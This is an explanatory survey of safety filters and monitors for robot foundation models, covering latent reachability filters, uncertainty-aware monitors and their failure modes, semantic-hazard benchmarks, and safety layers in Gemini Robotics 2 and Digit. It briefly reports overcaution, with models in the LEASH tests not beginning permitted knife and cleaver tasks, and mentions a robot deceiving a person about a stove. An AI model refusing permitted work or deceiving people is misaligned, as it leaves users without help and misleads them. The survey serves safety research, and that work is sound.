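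The training data made a large difference to safety. π0.5 collided in 60% of episodes in a safety test after training on demonstrations without obstacles. When it was trained on the collision-free demonstrations, it collided in 10% of episodes at the hardest level of hand avoidance. This supports the case for learned safety, although hitting a person's hand 10% of the time is still far too often for use in a kitchen.

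Cui and colleagues ran the semantic test on two models that reason about robot tasks without controlling the motors, but not on any VLA. They asked each model to judge an instruction together with a picture. RoboBrain2.0 refused 80% of the openly harmful instructions but only 40% and 20% at the two harder levels. RynnBrain-CoP refused 56%, 72% and 36% at the same three levels. A robot that relied on either model would carry out most of the instructions whose danger depends on context.

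Their filter addresses a different problem. Correcting each action in a VLA's chunk separately can make the arm jerk, so the filter corrects the whole chunk at once:

minimize Σ‖u_k − u_k,nominal‖² + λ Σ‖u_k − u_(k−1)‖² + ρ Σ ξ_k

subject to h(z_(k+1)) ≥ (1 − γ) h(z_k) − ξ_k and ξ_k ≥ 0

The λ term favors smooth motion. The state z_k is the predicted situation at step k, and h is the distance to the nearest obstacle minus a fixed margin. Each slack variable ξ_k allows the filter to violate the barrier condition with a penalty set by ρ, so the program always has a solution but no longer guarantees that the condition holds.

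Cui and colleagues demonstrate the filter on one real task. The robot, controlled by π0, had to put a bowl on a plate with a fragile bottle between them. It knocked the bottle over without the filter and went around it with the filter. Because h depends only on distance, the filter could lift a full bowl over a laptop to avoid touching the screen. It also corrects motion only when a new chunk begins, so it cannot respond to a hand that appears mid-chunk.

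### VLAs and the meaning of a task

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *HAZARDARENA*, tested VLAs on semantic hazards. They built pairs of simulated tasks that require almost the same motion, such as placing a power bank on a tray or on a stovetop. They trained four VLAs only on the safe versions of six tasks, then tested them on the unsafe versions.

π0, the best of the four, completed an average of 31% of the safe versions of the six tasks and 26% of the unsafe ones. Further training raised both figures. A policy may fail an unsafe task because it dropped the object rather than because it recognized the danger, so Chen, Gao and colleagues also recorded how often the arm reached the position just before the harmful step. In the electrical outlet task, π0 reached it in 78% of safe episodes and 80% of unsafe ones. The rate was substantially lower in unsafe episodes for only two of the six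 tasks, falling from 60% to 42% for pouring liquid onto electronics and from 35% to 11% for microwaving an egg.

They then added a separate check that could stop the arm before it reached this position. Handwritten rules about objects, such as keeping liquids away from electrical devices, caught every hazard, but they had been written for these same tasks. A vision-language model in the same role worked well for electrical and privacy hazards but raised the most false alarms about fire. It let the robot throw a gold ring or an identity card into the trash every time, so asking it several times and taking a vote would not have helped.

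### Harms without a region

Columns and boxes alone can't keep the robot from putting the ring in the trash can while still letting it throw away a banana peel, because the gripper follows the same path for both. A filter could make the trash can off limits whenever the robot holds something valuable, but another component would have to recognize which objects are valuable.

Some harms grow with exposure or depend on earlier actions. *SafeRelBench* (2026) tests whether a robot's planner can identify an otherwise valid action that is unsafe until another step has been done. For example, wiping a toaster is safe only after unplugging it. Sosa Guzmán and colleagues leave such harms to future work because their spatial relations cannot express them. An engineer can handle many of these harms by adding a clock or a memory to the state. With a variable for "unplugged", a shield can enforce the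 right order, as it kept the water tank's valve open for three seconds. Other filters learn to recognize failures from camera images, and *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) lets a user specify the constraint for such a filter in words.

Giving someone the wrong medicine is harder to prevent this way. Two white tablets can look identical, and the robot hands over both with the same motion. The right one depends on the prescription, what the person has already taken and perhaps a call from the doctor that morning. An engineer can define the failure set as "the patient receives the wrong tablet", but no camera can measure how close the robot is to that failure. Because a tablet is either right or wrong, a CBF cannot gradually slow the robot as it nears failure, and the filter can only permit the handover or block it.

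A robot can deceive someone without moving. If it says the stove is off when it is still on, it has sent no dangerous command to its motors. The harm depends on what the person believes and does next, and a filter on joint speeds measures neither. Developers can have a model check a robot's instructions and plans against written principles, as Google DeepMind does with its robot constitutions and ASIMOV benchmarks, but the model's judgment is itself learned.

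A separate mechanism can still hold back the tablet once something has identified it as wrong. A pharmacy database could identify the wrong tablet more reliably than a neural network, if the hospital keeps the database up to date and the robot can read the label. Where no such record exists, the robot depends on learned judgment, and putting that judgment in a separate module does not make it more accurate.

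## Latent safety filters: failures recognized from camera images

A robot arm lifts an open bag of candy by its closed end, and the candy falls out. An engineer can't describe this failure as a column or a margin around an object, because it depends on how the bag folds and the candy slides inside it. But anyone can recognize it in a photograph. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, use labeled images of this kind to build a latent safety filter. It has the same parts as a filter based on Hamilton-Jacobi reachability (a failure set, a safety value and a fallback policy), but learns all of them from data.

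### How the filter learns

The filter starts with a world model. One network, the encoder, compresses the camera images into a list of numbers z, the latent state. Another predicts the next latent state from the current one and the robot's action. The training data for the candy bag were 1,300 recordings: 1,000 of random motions, 150 of lifts without a spill and 150 of lifts with a spill.

People then mark the images that show a failure, and a small classifier ℓ learns to give safe images a positive score and failures a negative one. Its loss is

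average over safe images of max(0, δ − ℓ(z)) + average over failure images of max(0, δ + ℓ(z))

An image stops adding to the loss once its score is on the correct side of zero by at least δ. Latent states with negative scores form the failure set.

The classifier recognizes a spill only when the candy is already on the table. To find out when a spill becomes unavoidable, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy solve the safety Bellman equation:

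V(z) = min { ℓ(z), max over a of E[V(z′)] }

This is the earlier reachability recursion, except that the world model supplies the next state z′ and an average over its predictions, E, replaces the worst disturbance. Suppose ℓ is 1 while the candy is in the bag and −1 after a spill. Just after a sharp pull on the closed end, the candy is still inside, so ℓ is 1. If every action now leads to a spill, the best next value is −1, and V = min{1, −1} = −1.

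In a simulated task where the arm could knock over two red blocks, the classifier detected a failure at step 28, when the blocks had fallen. V was already negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip.

A latent state has hundreds or thousands of numbers, far too many for a grid, so reinforcement learning is used to approximate V and train the fallback policy. Training uses only the world model's predictions, which researchers call imagined futures, so it causes no further real spills. At runtime, the world model predicts the result of the policy's next action. If V of the predicted state is above a threshold, the robot carries out the action; otherwise, the fallback policy takes over. The threshold for the candy bag was 0.3 rather than zero, to allow for errors in the networks.

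### Tests with a car and a bag of candy

The latent filter was tested on a simulated car that had to avoid a round obstacle. The car's state has only three variables, so its safe set can be computed on a grid and used as an exact reference. Working from images, the filter classified 97.6% of states correctly, compared with 98.0% for a similar network that received the car's true position. Its fallback kept the car safe for 240 of the 250 starting states in which safety was possible, compared with 246 for the other network. Learning from images therefore reduced performance only slightly in this test, which used 2,000 recordings of a very simple world.

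For the candy test, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy deliberately trained a bad policy on demonstrations in which people lifted a secretly sealed bag by its closed end without spilling anything. With an open bag, this policy spilled candy in 11 of 15 runs. The filter reduced this to 4 of 15, and three of those four spills were a single piece. The filter barely affected a good policy, which lost one piece in 15 runs both with and without it. When a person steered the arm, the filter also stopped them from pulling the bag up sharply.

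The filter still worked with bags of other colors and with a black cloth on the table. It failed to prevent spills with two kinds of M&M's, whose bags are stiffer. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy suggest that the encoder recognized the new bags as similar, but that the world model had no data on how a stiffer bag moves.

The filter switches abruptly from one policy to the other, which can leave a task unfinished. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) found that such a filter prevented spills but also kept a policy from lifting the bag. They wanted to correct actions gradually, as the racing filter in *Safety with Agency* does, but a classifier trained on yes-or-no labels gives nearly the same high score to every state until just before a failure, so many different actions look equally safe. Their version, LatentCBF, penalizes steep changes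 in the classifier's output and trains V on the task policy's actions as well as the fallback's. On the real arm, LatentCBF finished the task safely in 80% of runs, compared with 38% for the switching filter.

### Hazards the camera does not show

A person can label a spill from a photograph, but some dangers, such as overheating, may not be visible in one. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), a robot arm held a pan of wax on a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax reached 72°C. A filter that used an ordinary camera failed to lift the pan in time in 85% of trials. With an infrared camera added, the filter succeeded in all 20 trials.

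Sometimes the camera shows the failure but gives no warning of it. In another test by Kim and colleagues, the arm tilted an opaque bottle of rice. The camera-only world model assigned a spill probability below 20% to more than half of the motions that caused a spill. With a touch sensor on the gripper, it made this mistake only once in 50 trials.

Overall accuracy can hide such a gap. A simple classifier on the camera's latent state labeled 87% of the wax images correctly, but its accuracy was only 63% when the overheated and safe classes were weighted equally. Kim and colleagues improved safety with an ordinary camera by adding infrared images during training only, although the filter became more conservative. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) combines a camera with laser ranging (LiDAR) in a latent filter that steers a Unitree G1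 humanoid around obstacles.

### Imagined escapes

A world model can also predict a safe outcome because it has no data on the dangerous one. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) shows this with a simulated car and two forbidden regions, one of which the car never entered in the training data. When the world model predicted the result of driving into that region, the car in the predicted images jumped to a safe place. A filter trained on such predictions learns that the region is harmless.

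Their filter, UNISafe, trains several networks to predict the next latent state and measures how much they disagree. Disagreement u above a limit ε counts as a failure, even if the predicted image looks safe:

new margin = min { ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) }

where κ is a positive constant. Because this margin goes into the Bellman equation, the fallback learns to steer back toward familiar situations before the predictions become unreliable.

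Seo and colleagues set ε by conformal prediction, a statistical method that chooses a threshold using examples held out from training. This guarantees that UNISafe will rarely flag a familiar situation as unfamiliar, but it does not limit how often UNISafe fails to flag an unfamiliar one, which is the error that causes accidents.

In one simulated task, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three while keeping the top block on the bottom one. The results come from 1,000 starting positions.

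| Filter | Finished safely | Failed | Ran out of time | Filter active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Original latent filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7.2% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 37.7% |

UNISafe prevented a third of the original filter's failures, but it was active about five times as often. It also failed less often on a real arm playing Jenga, when Seo and colleagues replayed 50 recorded motions that had made the tower collapse.

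Disagreement between networks reveals an error only if they make different mistakes. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) put a slippery patch in a simulated car's path, where the car moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. UNISafe's networks had all learned the training speed, so they made the same wrong prediction, and the car crashed. Cao and Bansal instead compare each predicted latent state with the one the encoder computes from the next camera image. Their filter then uses the lowest V among all latent states within a radius q of the new prediction. The radius grows after large errors, up to a fixed maximum, and shrinks after small ones.

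In 480 runs, a real robot arm replayed recorded attempts to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a trash can. Some recordings ended with the tomato outside the can, and the filter had to prevent this. When a sudden jerk threw the tomato, the new filter and UNISafe both prevented many failures, while the original latent filter prevented few. When the camera images arrived ten steps late, the new filter prevented twice as many failures as the best of the other filters. In a simulated task with a globe and a vase, UNISafe had the fewest failures under such disturbances, but the arm often stalled because UNISafe kept classifying the situation as unfamiliar.

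Cao and Bansal prove a limit on how often the prediction error exceeds the radius. With the settings for the real arm, there is at least a 75% chance that this happens in at most a fraction 0.45 + 17/T of the steps, where T is the number of steps. For a ten-second run of 150 steps, the limit is 56%. The experiments are much stronger evidence for the method than this bound. Cao and Bansal also acknowledge that the filter is reactive. It detects a slippery patch of floor only after its first wrong prediction, which may be too late if a person is standing on the other side.

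### When safe and unsafe states look the same

These remedies make the filter more cautious, and it may already be cautious because its encoder discards most of what is in an image. If a safe state and an unsafe state produce the same latent state, the filter has to treat them alike, however well its classifier is trained.

Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) measure this effect in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*. They group recorded transitions, each a state and an action that turned out safe or unsafe, into cells with similar latent states and actions. Suppose one cell contains nine safe transitions and one unsafe one. A filter that makes one decision per cell must either approve all ten, including the unsafe one, or refuse all ten, including the nine safe ones. If the only other cell contains 11 safe transitions and no unsafe ones, a filter that refuses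 every recorded unsafe transition must also refuse 9 of the 20 safe ones, or 45%.

Mootz and colleagues call this share the overlap:

overlap = safe transitions in cells that also contain an unsafe one / all safe transitions

They prove that this is the smallest share of safe transitions such a filter can refuse without approving any recorded unsafe one. The proof repeats the count from the example for every cell.

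Mootz and colleagues used the overlap to compare three designs in a simulated maze, where a ball had to reach a goal without touching the walls or a randomly placed block. In the first design, the world model trains without safety labels and a classifier learns from its latent state. The second also uses the labels to train the world model. The third trains a separate encoder on safety labels alone. They set each filter's threshold so that it approved about 2% of unsafe actions.

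| Design | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Unsafe actions near the block approved | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on the world model | 96–97% | 30.2% | 15.3% | 39% |
| Labels in the world model's training | 94–96% | 31.8% | 11.6% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 44–46% | 16.1% | 2.9% | 72% |

Without a filter, the ball also reached 72% of the reachable goals, but 37% of all episodes ended in contact with a wall and 11% in contact with the block. The separate encoder cut these rates to 6% and 1%. The other two designs had even fewer wall contacts, largely because they often stopped the ball altogether.

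The world model's latent state had almost no information about the block, although the block was plainly visible in the images. Mootz and colleagues tested this with 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one scene and unsafe in the other. The filter on the ordinary world model refused the action in both scenes of 484 pairs and approved it in both scenes of the other 116, so it was wrong about one scene in every pair. It could still meet the 2% target on average because most unsafe actions involved walls, even though its error rate for the block was 15.3%.

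The overlap is a rough measure because it depends on the size of the cells. With twice as many cells, it fell to 37% for the separate encoder and about 85% for the ordinary world model. A trained classifier can also give different outputs within a cell, which is why the filters blocked far fewer safe actions than the overlap suggests. Perfect information doesn't guarantee a permissive filter either. A classifier that received the exact positions of the ball and block blocked 25.9% of safe actions, more than the separate encoder. These results come from one maze, but they give developers a reason to keep the filter's perception separate from the planner's.

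### Changing the constraint at runtime

A latent filter trained to prevent spills does not guard against toppling a vase until someone labels new images and trains a new value function. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user specify the outcome to avoid by giving the filter an image of it. The margin is the negative of the similarity between the current latent state and the latent state of that image. During training, any recorded image can serve as the failure image. Conformal prediction sets how similar a state must be to the image to count as a failure.

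In the car simulation, AnySafe kept the car safe for 92.4% of starting states where safety was possible, compared with 90.8% for a latent filter trained on a single obstacle. On a real table, a robot arm swept chocolates with a brush while keeping them away from whichever area was shown in the picture. Over 30 replayed motions, the chocolates were within the threshold distance of the forbidden area less than 2% of the time.

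A photograph alone doesn't identify what is wrong with a scene. A photograph of chocolates in a corner could mean "keep the chocolates out of the corner" or "keep the brush out of it". AnySafe resolves this ambiguity during training, when an extra network learns from labels to treat scenes as similar if their objects are in similar positions. Using the raw latent state instead lowered its balanced accuracy for the car from 94% to 76%. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs many such labels and works only with images like those in the world model's training data.

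A person can state the constraint more directly in words. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai train one filter that receives a sentence such as "avoid the wine bottle" along with the images. The filter uses the internal representation of π0.5, which already combines images, words and the arm's position. In a pick-and-place task, collisions fell from 76% to 46%, but task success fell from 100% to 40%. In a table-wiping task, collisions fell only from 84% to 72%, and the arm wiped 6% of the dirt instead of 62%.

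To check whether the filter followed the sentence, the researchers sent the arm toward the object named in the sentence and, in a separate run, toward another object the arm was allowed to touch. They repeated the test with objects that had not appeared in the filter's training.

| Task and objects | Touched the forbidden object | Touched the permitted object |
|---|---|---|
| Pick and place, familiar | 26% | 74% |
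| Pick and place, new | 52% | 60% |
| Wiping, familiar | 38% | 56% |
| Wiping, new | 56% | 70% |

In the pick-and-place task, the filter could barely distinguish the two objects when they were new. It generalized better when the sentence specified which colored block to pick up next. With three blocks, the arm picked them in the right order in 82% of runs with new colors, about the same as with familiar ones. With four blocks, the rate fell from 64% with familiar colors to 44% with new ones.

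Tabbara, Yang and Sibai conclude that the filter partly transfers to new instances of the constraints it was trained on, but they do not claim that it can enforce new types of constraint. "Don't spill the water" is a different type from "avoid the bottle". Training still depended on a handwritten distance formula to define failure. They tested eleven vision-language models as a replacement for the formula, and the most accurate, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognized only 56.4% of failures.

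### Detecting danger and choosing an action

Researchers usually evaluate learned safety models by how well they separate dangerous situations from safe ones. But a filter that chooses between actions must identify which action is safer in the robot's current situation. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (Bolla, 2026) tests the two abilities separately.

At each decision, a VLA such as π0.5 proposed 16 short action sequences. Learned critics then estimated the probability that each would break a safety rule, for instance by pushing an unrelated object more than 5 mm. Bolla scored the critics by AUROC, the probability that a critic gives a randomly chosen unsafe case a higher risk than a randomly chosen safe one. Random guessing would score 0.5.

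Across different situations, critics that received the proposed actions scored between 0.778 and 0.864. A critic that received only the current state also scored 0.864. When comparing the 16 proposals in a single situation, the critics that received the actions scored only 0.551 to 0.560. They had mostly learned that a gripper next to a wine glass is dangerous, which is true of all 16 proposals and doesn't help to choose between them.

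Better predictions made the choice possible. When Bolla used an exact copy of the simulator as the world model, the share of π0.5's episodes without a violation rose from 70.5% to 94.0% on a set of long tasks, while task success fell from 88% to 83%. But a typical error of 3.18 mm in the objects' positions removed 70% of the safety gain on another set of tasks. The exact method is also too slow for a real robot because it took five to eight seconds on Bolla's computer whenever the first proposal looked unsafe.

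A latent filter that detects danger and switches to a fallback can still have this problem, because the fallback is itself a policy trained to take the action with the highest learned value. If that value barely distinguishes between actions, the filter can intervene at the right moment and still do the wrong thing. In Bolla's tests, trying two fixed fallbacks, such as lifting the gripper, achieved most of the gain without ranking the VLA's other proposals, but the exact simulator had to confirm that a fallback would help. Bolla did not test the reachability values that latent filters learn. Better data might also produce better rankings, because only 1,641 of the 46,202 training decisions included both safe and unsafe proposals.

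### Does it still differ from a learned preference?

Like a preference model, a latent filter learns from people's judgments. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai asked vision-language models which of two robot states was safer, as a possible way to learn the failure function from comparisons. A filter that used such a function would contain a preference model.

The filter uses this judgment differently from a preference model. If the four moments of a lift score 1, 1, −1 and 1, a preference model adds these to get 2, whereas the filter takes the minimum, −1, which no amount of progress on the task can raise. The person labeling the images also only has to recognize the spill itself. Solving the Bellman equation then identifies which earlier motions lead to it.

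Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy compared these ways of using safety labels in the task where the arm had to lift a green block from between the red blocks. They trained one policy with a penalty for knocking over the red blocks. They then added either the latent filter or a filter that estimates the risk of a violation, as in constrained training. Both filters used the same world model and failure classifier. Each row comes from 50 runs.

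| Method | Finished safely | Knocked a block over | Did not finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty in training only | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| With risk filter, limit 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| With risk filter, limit 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| With latent filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The difference between 20% and 22% or 28% may be chance, but only the latent filter reduced accidents substantially without leaving tasks unfinished. The comparison includes only one threshold for the latent filter, so it doesn't show whether this filter is also less sensitive to the choice of threshold.

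The separation from ordinary rewards is incomplete because the Bellman equation averages over imagined futures. If an action has a 10% chance of a spill, worth −1, and a 90% chance of a safe result, worth 1, its value is 0.8. With the threshold of 0.4 used for the blocks, the filter would allow any action with a spill risk below 30%. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy mention that the filter could use the worst of several predictions instead of the average. This would make it stricter, but only about outcomes that the world model can predict.

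They also state that their filter has no formal assurance, because the world model, the classifier and the value function may each be wrong. A buyer would have to test it much like a trained policy. Still, one practical advantage is that the same candy filter worked with a person and two policies without being retrained.

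## Gemini Robotics 2 and Digit: safety layers in commercial robots

Google DeepMind supplies models that control other companies' robots, and Agility Robotics sells a humanoid called Digit. Both companies combine learned and enforced safety, and both have shown a humanoid that stops when a person comes near. Agility wants this feature to replace the barriers around its robots, but Google DeepMind tells customers not to use its model for safety-critical work.

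### The models and the layers beneath them

Google DeepMind released the Gemini Robotics 2 family on July 30, 2026. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, describes three models. Gemini Robotics 2 is a VLA that can control a whole humanoid, including its legs and fingers. On-Device 2 is a smaller VLA that runs on the robot. Gemini Robotics ER 2 (ER stands for "embodied reasoning") is a vision-language model that watches the scene, talks to the user and plans.

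ER 2 doesn't move any joints. It divides a task into steps and calls the VLA to carry out each one, in the same way that it can call navigation software or a web search. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), a model card that describes the smaller VLA and its limits, recommends further layers around it:

| Layer | Job | Harm it should prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model, such as ER 2 | Decides which steps the VLA should carry out | Semantic harm |
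| VLA | Turns each step into motion | No specific harm assigned |
| Low-level controllers | Plan paths, keep balance and control force | Collisions, falls and excessive force |
| Functional safety mechanisms | Depend on the robot's hardware | Injury when other parts fail |

This division makes sense because a geometric filter cannot recognize most semantic harm. But Google DeepMind supplies only the top two layers, both learned, and recommends that developers add the other two. It tested On-Device 2 for collision rates and behavior in unfamiliar situations, mostly on two-armed robots that stood in place. According to the card, the risks of walking robots are outside the model's scope.

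### Robot constitutions

Google DeepMind first gave its robots semantic rules as a handwritten list in AutoRT, a system introduced in 2024 in which language models chose tasks for robots collecting training data. Slashdot's *Google's DeepMind Unveils Safer Robot Advances With 'Robot Constitution'* describes the rules as prompts instructing the models to avoid tasks involving people, animals, sharp objects or electrical appliances.

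In March 2025, *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* proposed generating a robot's safety rules from data and then refining them. The researchers used pictures of real scenes and hospital injury reports to produce examples of undesirable situations, and a language model wrote rules from these examples. Broad rules can be too conservative, as when a ban on all sharp objects stops a robot from slicing bread, so an automatic process then amended the rules to make them more nuanced. For instance, it might change "never hand anyone a knife" to allow a robot to offer the handle first. The final constitution goes into the prompt of a model that judges whether an action is acceptable.

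With the best generated constitution, the model's judgments matched people's in 84.3% of cases, a higher rate than with human-written constitutions. The agreement rate gives equal weight to overcautious and dangerous errors. A model that forbids slicing bread loses one point, the same as a model that permits a metal cup in the microwave.

Engineers can read a constitution and correct a bad rule, which they cannot do with the weights of a preference model. However, a neural network still has to determine whether a rule applies to the scene, so even a good rule about knives does not help if the network misidentifies a knife as a spatula.

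### The ASIMOV benchmarks

The 2025 constitutions paper also introduced the ASIMOV benchmark, which tests whether models recognize undesirable situations. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, extended it to the limits of particular robots and to dangers that develop over time. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing deployed robots, describes the three parts of the new version, ASIMOV-2.0:

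- Injury: does the model understand how likely and how severe an injury is, given text, images or video?
- Constraints: does it obey limits on force, reach and operation for a specific robot?
- Video: does it notice a risk as it develops?

Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* illustrates the video task with an example of a child near an electrical outlet. The model identifies electric shock as the risk and puts the last moment to intervene at 3.5 seconds.

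According to *ARC*, every major model broke at least 30% of the constraints when it had to consider the robot's limits, physics and images together. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, all of which now have successors. Jindal and colleagues also trained models to reason explicitly about a robot's limits, and these models did best on tests of constraint satisfaction.

Google DeepMind introduced the ASIMOV-Agentic benchmark with Gemini Robotics 2 to test how a model behaves when it directs a VLA. A model can identify a cup as too hot for a child and still call the VLA to hand it over. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) lists four abilities: enforcing safety constraints, monitoring the surroundings, judging whether a task is physically possible, and asking a person for clarification. Parada adds that the model should refuse unsafe tool calls.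 Neither announcement gives an ASIMOV-Agentic score.

Hansen and Xu do compare models on two other tests. The safety instruction test measures whether a model respects physical constraints while reasoning about a task, and the human proximity test measures how well it detects people nearby. ER 2 beat its predecessor, ER 1.6, and other leading models on both. Hansen and Xu chart the results but don't state error rates in the text. The ranking can help a buyer choose a model, but the buyer would need the error rate to know how often the robot will overlook a person.

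*ARC* objects more broadly that ASIMOV-Agentic evaluates a model under test conditions, but does not certify the complete robot or establish what it may do at a particular site. This objection helps *ARC* make the case for its own scheme to fill the gap, but it is still sound. The same ER 2 model could supervise a small arm with soft grippers or a heavy humanoid, and failing to detect a person would have very different consequences in each case.

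### A stop without a safety rating

Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 "successfully halts a humanoid robot when a person is nearby" and resumes work only when the area is clear. Parada calls this kind of stop a key requirement in collaborative safety standards. They don't claim in either announcement that ER 2's stop is safety-rated. On its earlier safety page for Gemini Robotics 1.5, Google DeepMind wrote that the models would stop work when they detected a person, but that this was "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

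Google DeepMind's current model card for its reasoning model, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), prohibits customers from using the model for safety-critical work, such as in healthcare, transportation or any other area where a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or property damage. Taken literally, the last category includes most workplaces where people work near a robot strong enough to hurt them. In those workplaces, a developer can use ER 2's stop as additional protection only if the robot would be safe without it, and the restrictions may prohibit even that use.

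A learned model can also be too cautious to be useful. *LEASH* (2026) tested general-purpose models that directed a real robot arm near people. The tasks included moving a cleaver around a hand and giving someone a small knife. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon never completed either of these tasks safely, and in many trials the robot did not begin the required movement. The two GPT models had rarely declined such tasks in simulation, so a developer who tested them only there would have missed the problem. ER 2 was not among these four models, but it must also balance helping a person against keeping away from them.

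### What a safety rating requires

Every part of a safety-rated function has to work reliably, from the sensor that detects a person to the brakes or motors that stop the machine. The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, revised in 2025. ISO 13849 covers the reliability of the control system.

*How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) turns several protective measures from ISO 10218 into rules for a language model that directs a humanoid. Under speed and separation monitoring, for example, the robot may move at no more than 30% of its maximum speed when a person is less than 1 m away, and it must stop if the person comes closer than a set minimum. The model receives these rules once, at the beginning. The camera that measures the distances is not safety-rated, so the test measures only whether the model obeys the rules and cannot serve as evidence that a person is protected.

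The required distance depends on the whole chain's response time. The cart with 0.6 m of clearance could travel at up to 1.55 m/s if it braked immediately, but the limit falls to 0.84 m/s if the brakes engage after half a second and 0.53 m/s if they engage after one second. An engineer therefore needs a guaranteed maximum delay, not just a good average. Developers reach ER 2 over a network, where delays vary and the connection can fail. A safety-rated design would have to detect a lost connection and bring the robot to a safe state without the model.

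ISO 13849 expresses the reliability of safety functions in performance levels from a to e. At level d, a common target for industrial robots, a safety function must average less than one dangerous failure per million hours, or about 114 years of continuous operation. Engineers usually build these functions with two channels so that one broken part cannot disable the protection. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports that Digit's safety controller has functions that meet level d.

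Manufacturers cannot establish such a low failure rate just by running the robot. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) puts Digit's total operating time at more than 65,000 hours. Even 65,000 hours without a dangerous failure would show, at 95% confidence, only that such failures happen less than about once in 22,000 hours. Demonstrating level d this way would take three million hours without a dangerous failure. Engineers instead calculate the rate from the failure rates of individual parts, the amount of redundancy and the share of faults that the system detects itself.

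This calculation doesn't work for a neural network that fails to recognize a crouching person, because no part has broken. Suppose ten people an hour approach a robot and its detector misses one in a thousand. The robot would miss someone every 100 hours, which is 10,000 times the rate of dangerous failures that level d allows. The comparison is rough, since not every missed person gets hurt, but it shows that a detector with a high benchmark score can still fall far short of what a safety function requires.

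### Why Digit cannot simply switch off

Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* explains why the company has changed Digit's safety system several times. Early in Digit's third generation, the robot had only a remote emergency stop. Agility then added a safety controller outside the robot, but Digit fell over if communication with it failed. Agility next added an onboard safety controller, which serves as Digit's enforced layer. This dedicated industrial computer can intervene when the main control system has a software fault or makes a bad decision.

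Cutting power to a standing humanoid might stop a moving arm but make the robot fall, because it needs its motors to stay upright. When an ordinary factory arm loses power, its brakes can lock the joints and hold it still. If we model the humanoid as a rigid pole with its weight concentrated 1 m above the floor, a small lean doubles about every 0.22 seconds once the robot stops correcting it. A 1.8 m robot can land on someone nearly 1.8 m away.

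Digit therefore uses a category 1 stop, in which the motors stay powered until the robot has come to a controlled halt. This gives Digit time to stop without falling, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. In safety-filter terms, the controlled stop is Digit's fallback. Falling away from a person, as FAITH's humanoid did, would be a poor fallback in a crowded warehouse.

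Even with these measures, Agility kept its deployed robots behind physical barriers. On September 15, 2026, it unveiled Digit 5, which is supposed to work without barriers. Agility calls the goal cooperative safety, in which people and robots share a space but stay a safe distance apart. Tech Briefs distinguishes this from collaborative safety, where a person and a robot can handle the same object at the same time. Digit 5's safety concept therefore excludes the kind of knife handover that the models in *LEASH* failed to complete.

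### What makes Digit kneel

Digit 5 uses AI algorithms and several kinds of sensor to look for people continuously, according to an Agility announcement quoted in *New Humanoid Worker Bot Seems to Cower When It Encounters Humans* (Pearl, 2026). When it detects someone, it reacts by "autonomously avoiding, stopping or assuming a seated position". *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear When You Come Close* (Tangermann, 2026) describes the company's video, in which the robot drops to its knees when someone comes around a corner.

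Digit's sitting, which the headlines compare to fear, has a simpler mechanical explanation. A low robot with more of its body on the floor can rest without balancing, and it doesn't reach as far if it tips over. A sitting robot could therefore lose power without falling on anyone. In McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, Agility's chief executive describes a similar sequence, in which the robot first has to recognize a person and then power off parts of itself. *Built for the Real World* does not give the distance at which Digit reacts or explain when it sits instead of stopping.

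Digit needs that distance because sitting takes time. Safety engineers commonly assume that people walk at 1.6 m/s. If Digit took two seconds to sit, it would have to start when the person was at least 3.2 m beyond the reach of its arms. Someone who appears around a corner may already be closer than that.

The safety controller can be conventional, but, as with AEGIS, its information about the surroundings comes from learned perception. Agility runs the person detector on IGX Thor, an onboard Nvidia computer that is part of Nvidia's Halos for Robotics safety platform, so detection doesn't depend on a network connection. A safe computing platform can also help detect hardware and software faults, but it cannot by itself establish that the detector recognizes a person kneeling behind a pallet.

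Agility Robotics acknowledges this problem and wants to measure how well its AI models perform, identify why they fail, and keep monitoring them after deployment in case conditions change. It is contributing to ISO/IEC TS 22440, a specification on the use of AI in safety functions, and to ISO 25785-1, a safety standard for industrial robots that have to balance. Working groups were still writing the rules for such robots when Agility published its account, so meeting the established standards for arms and controllers does not show that a humanoid is safe to operate without barriers.

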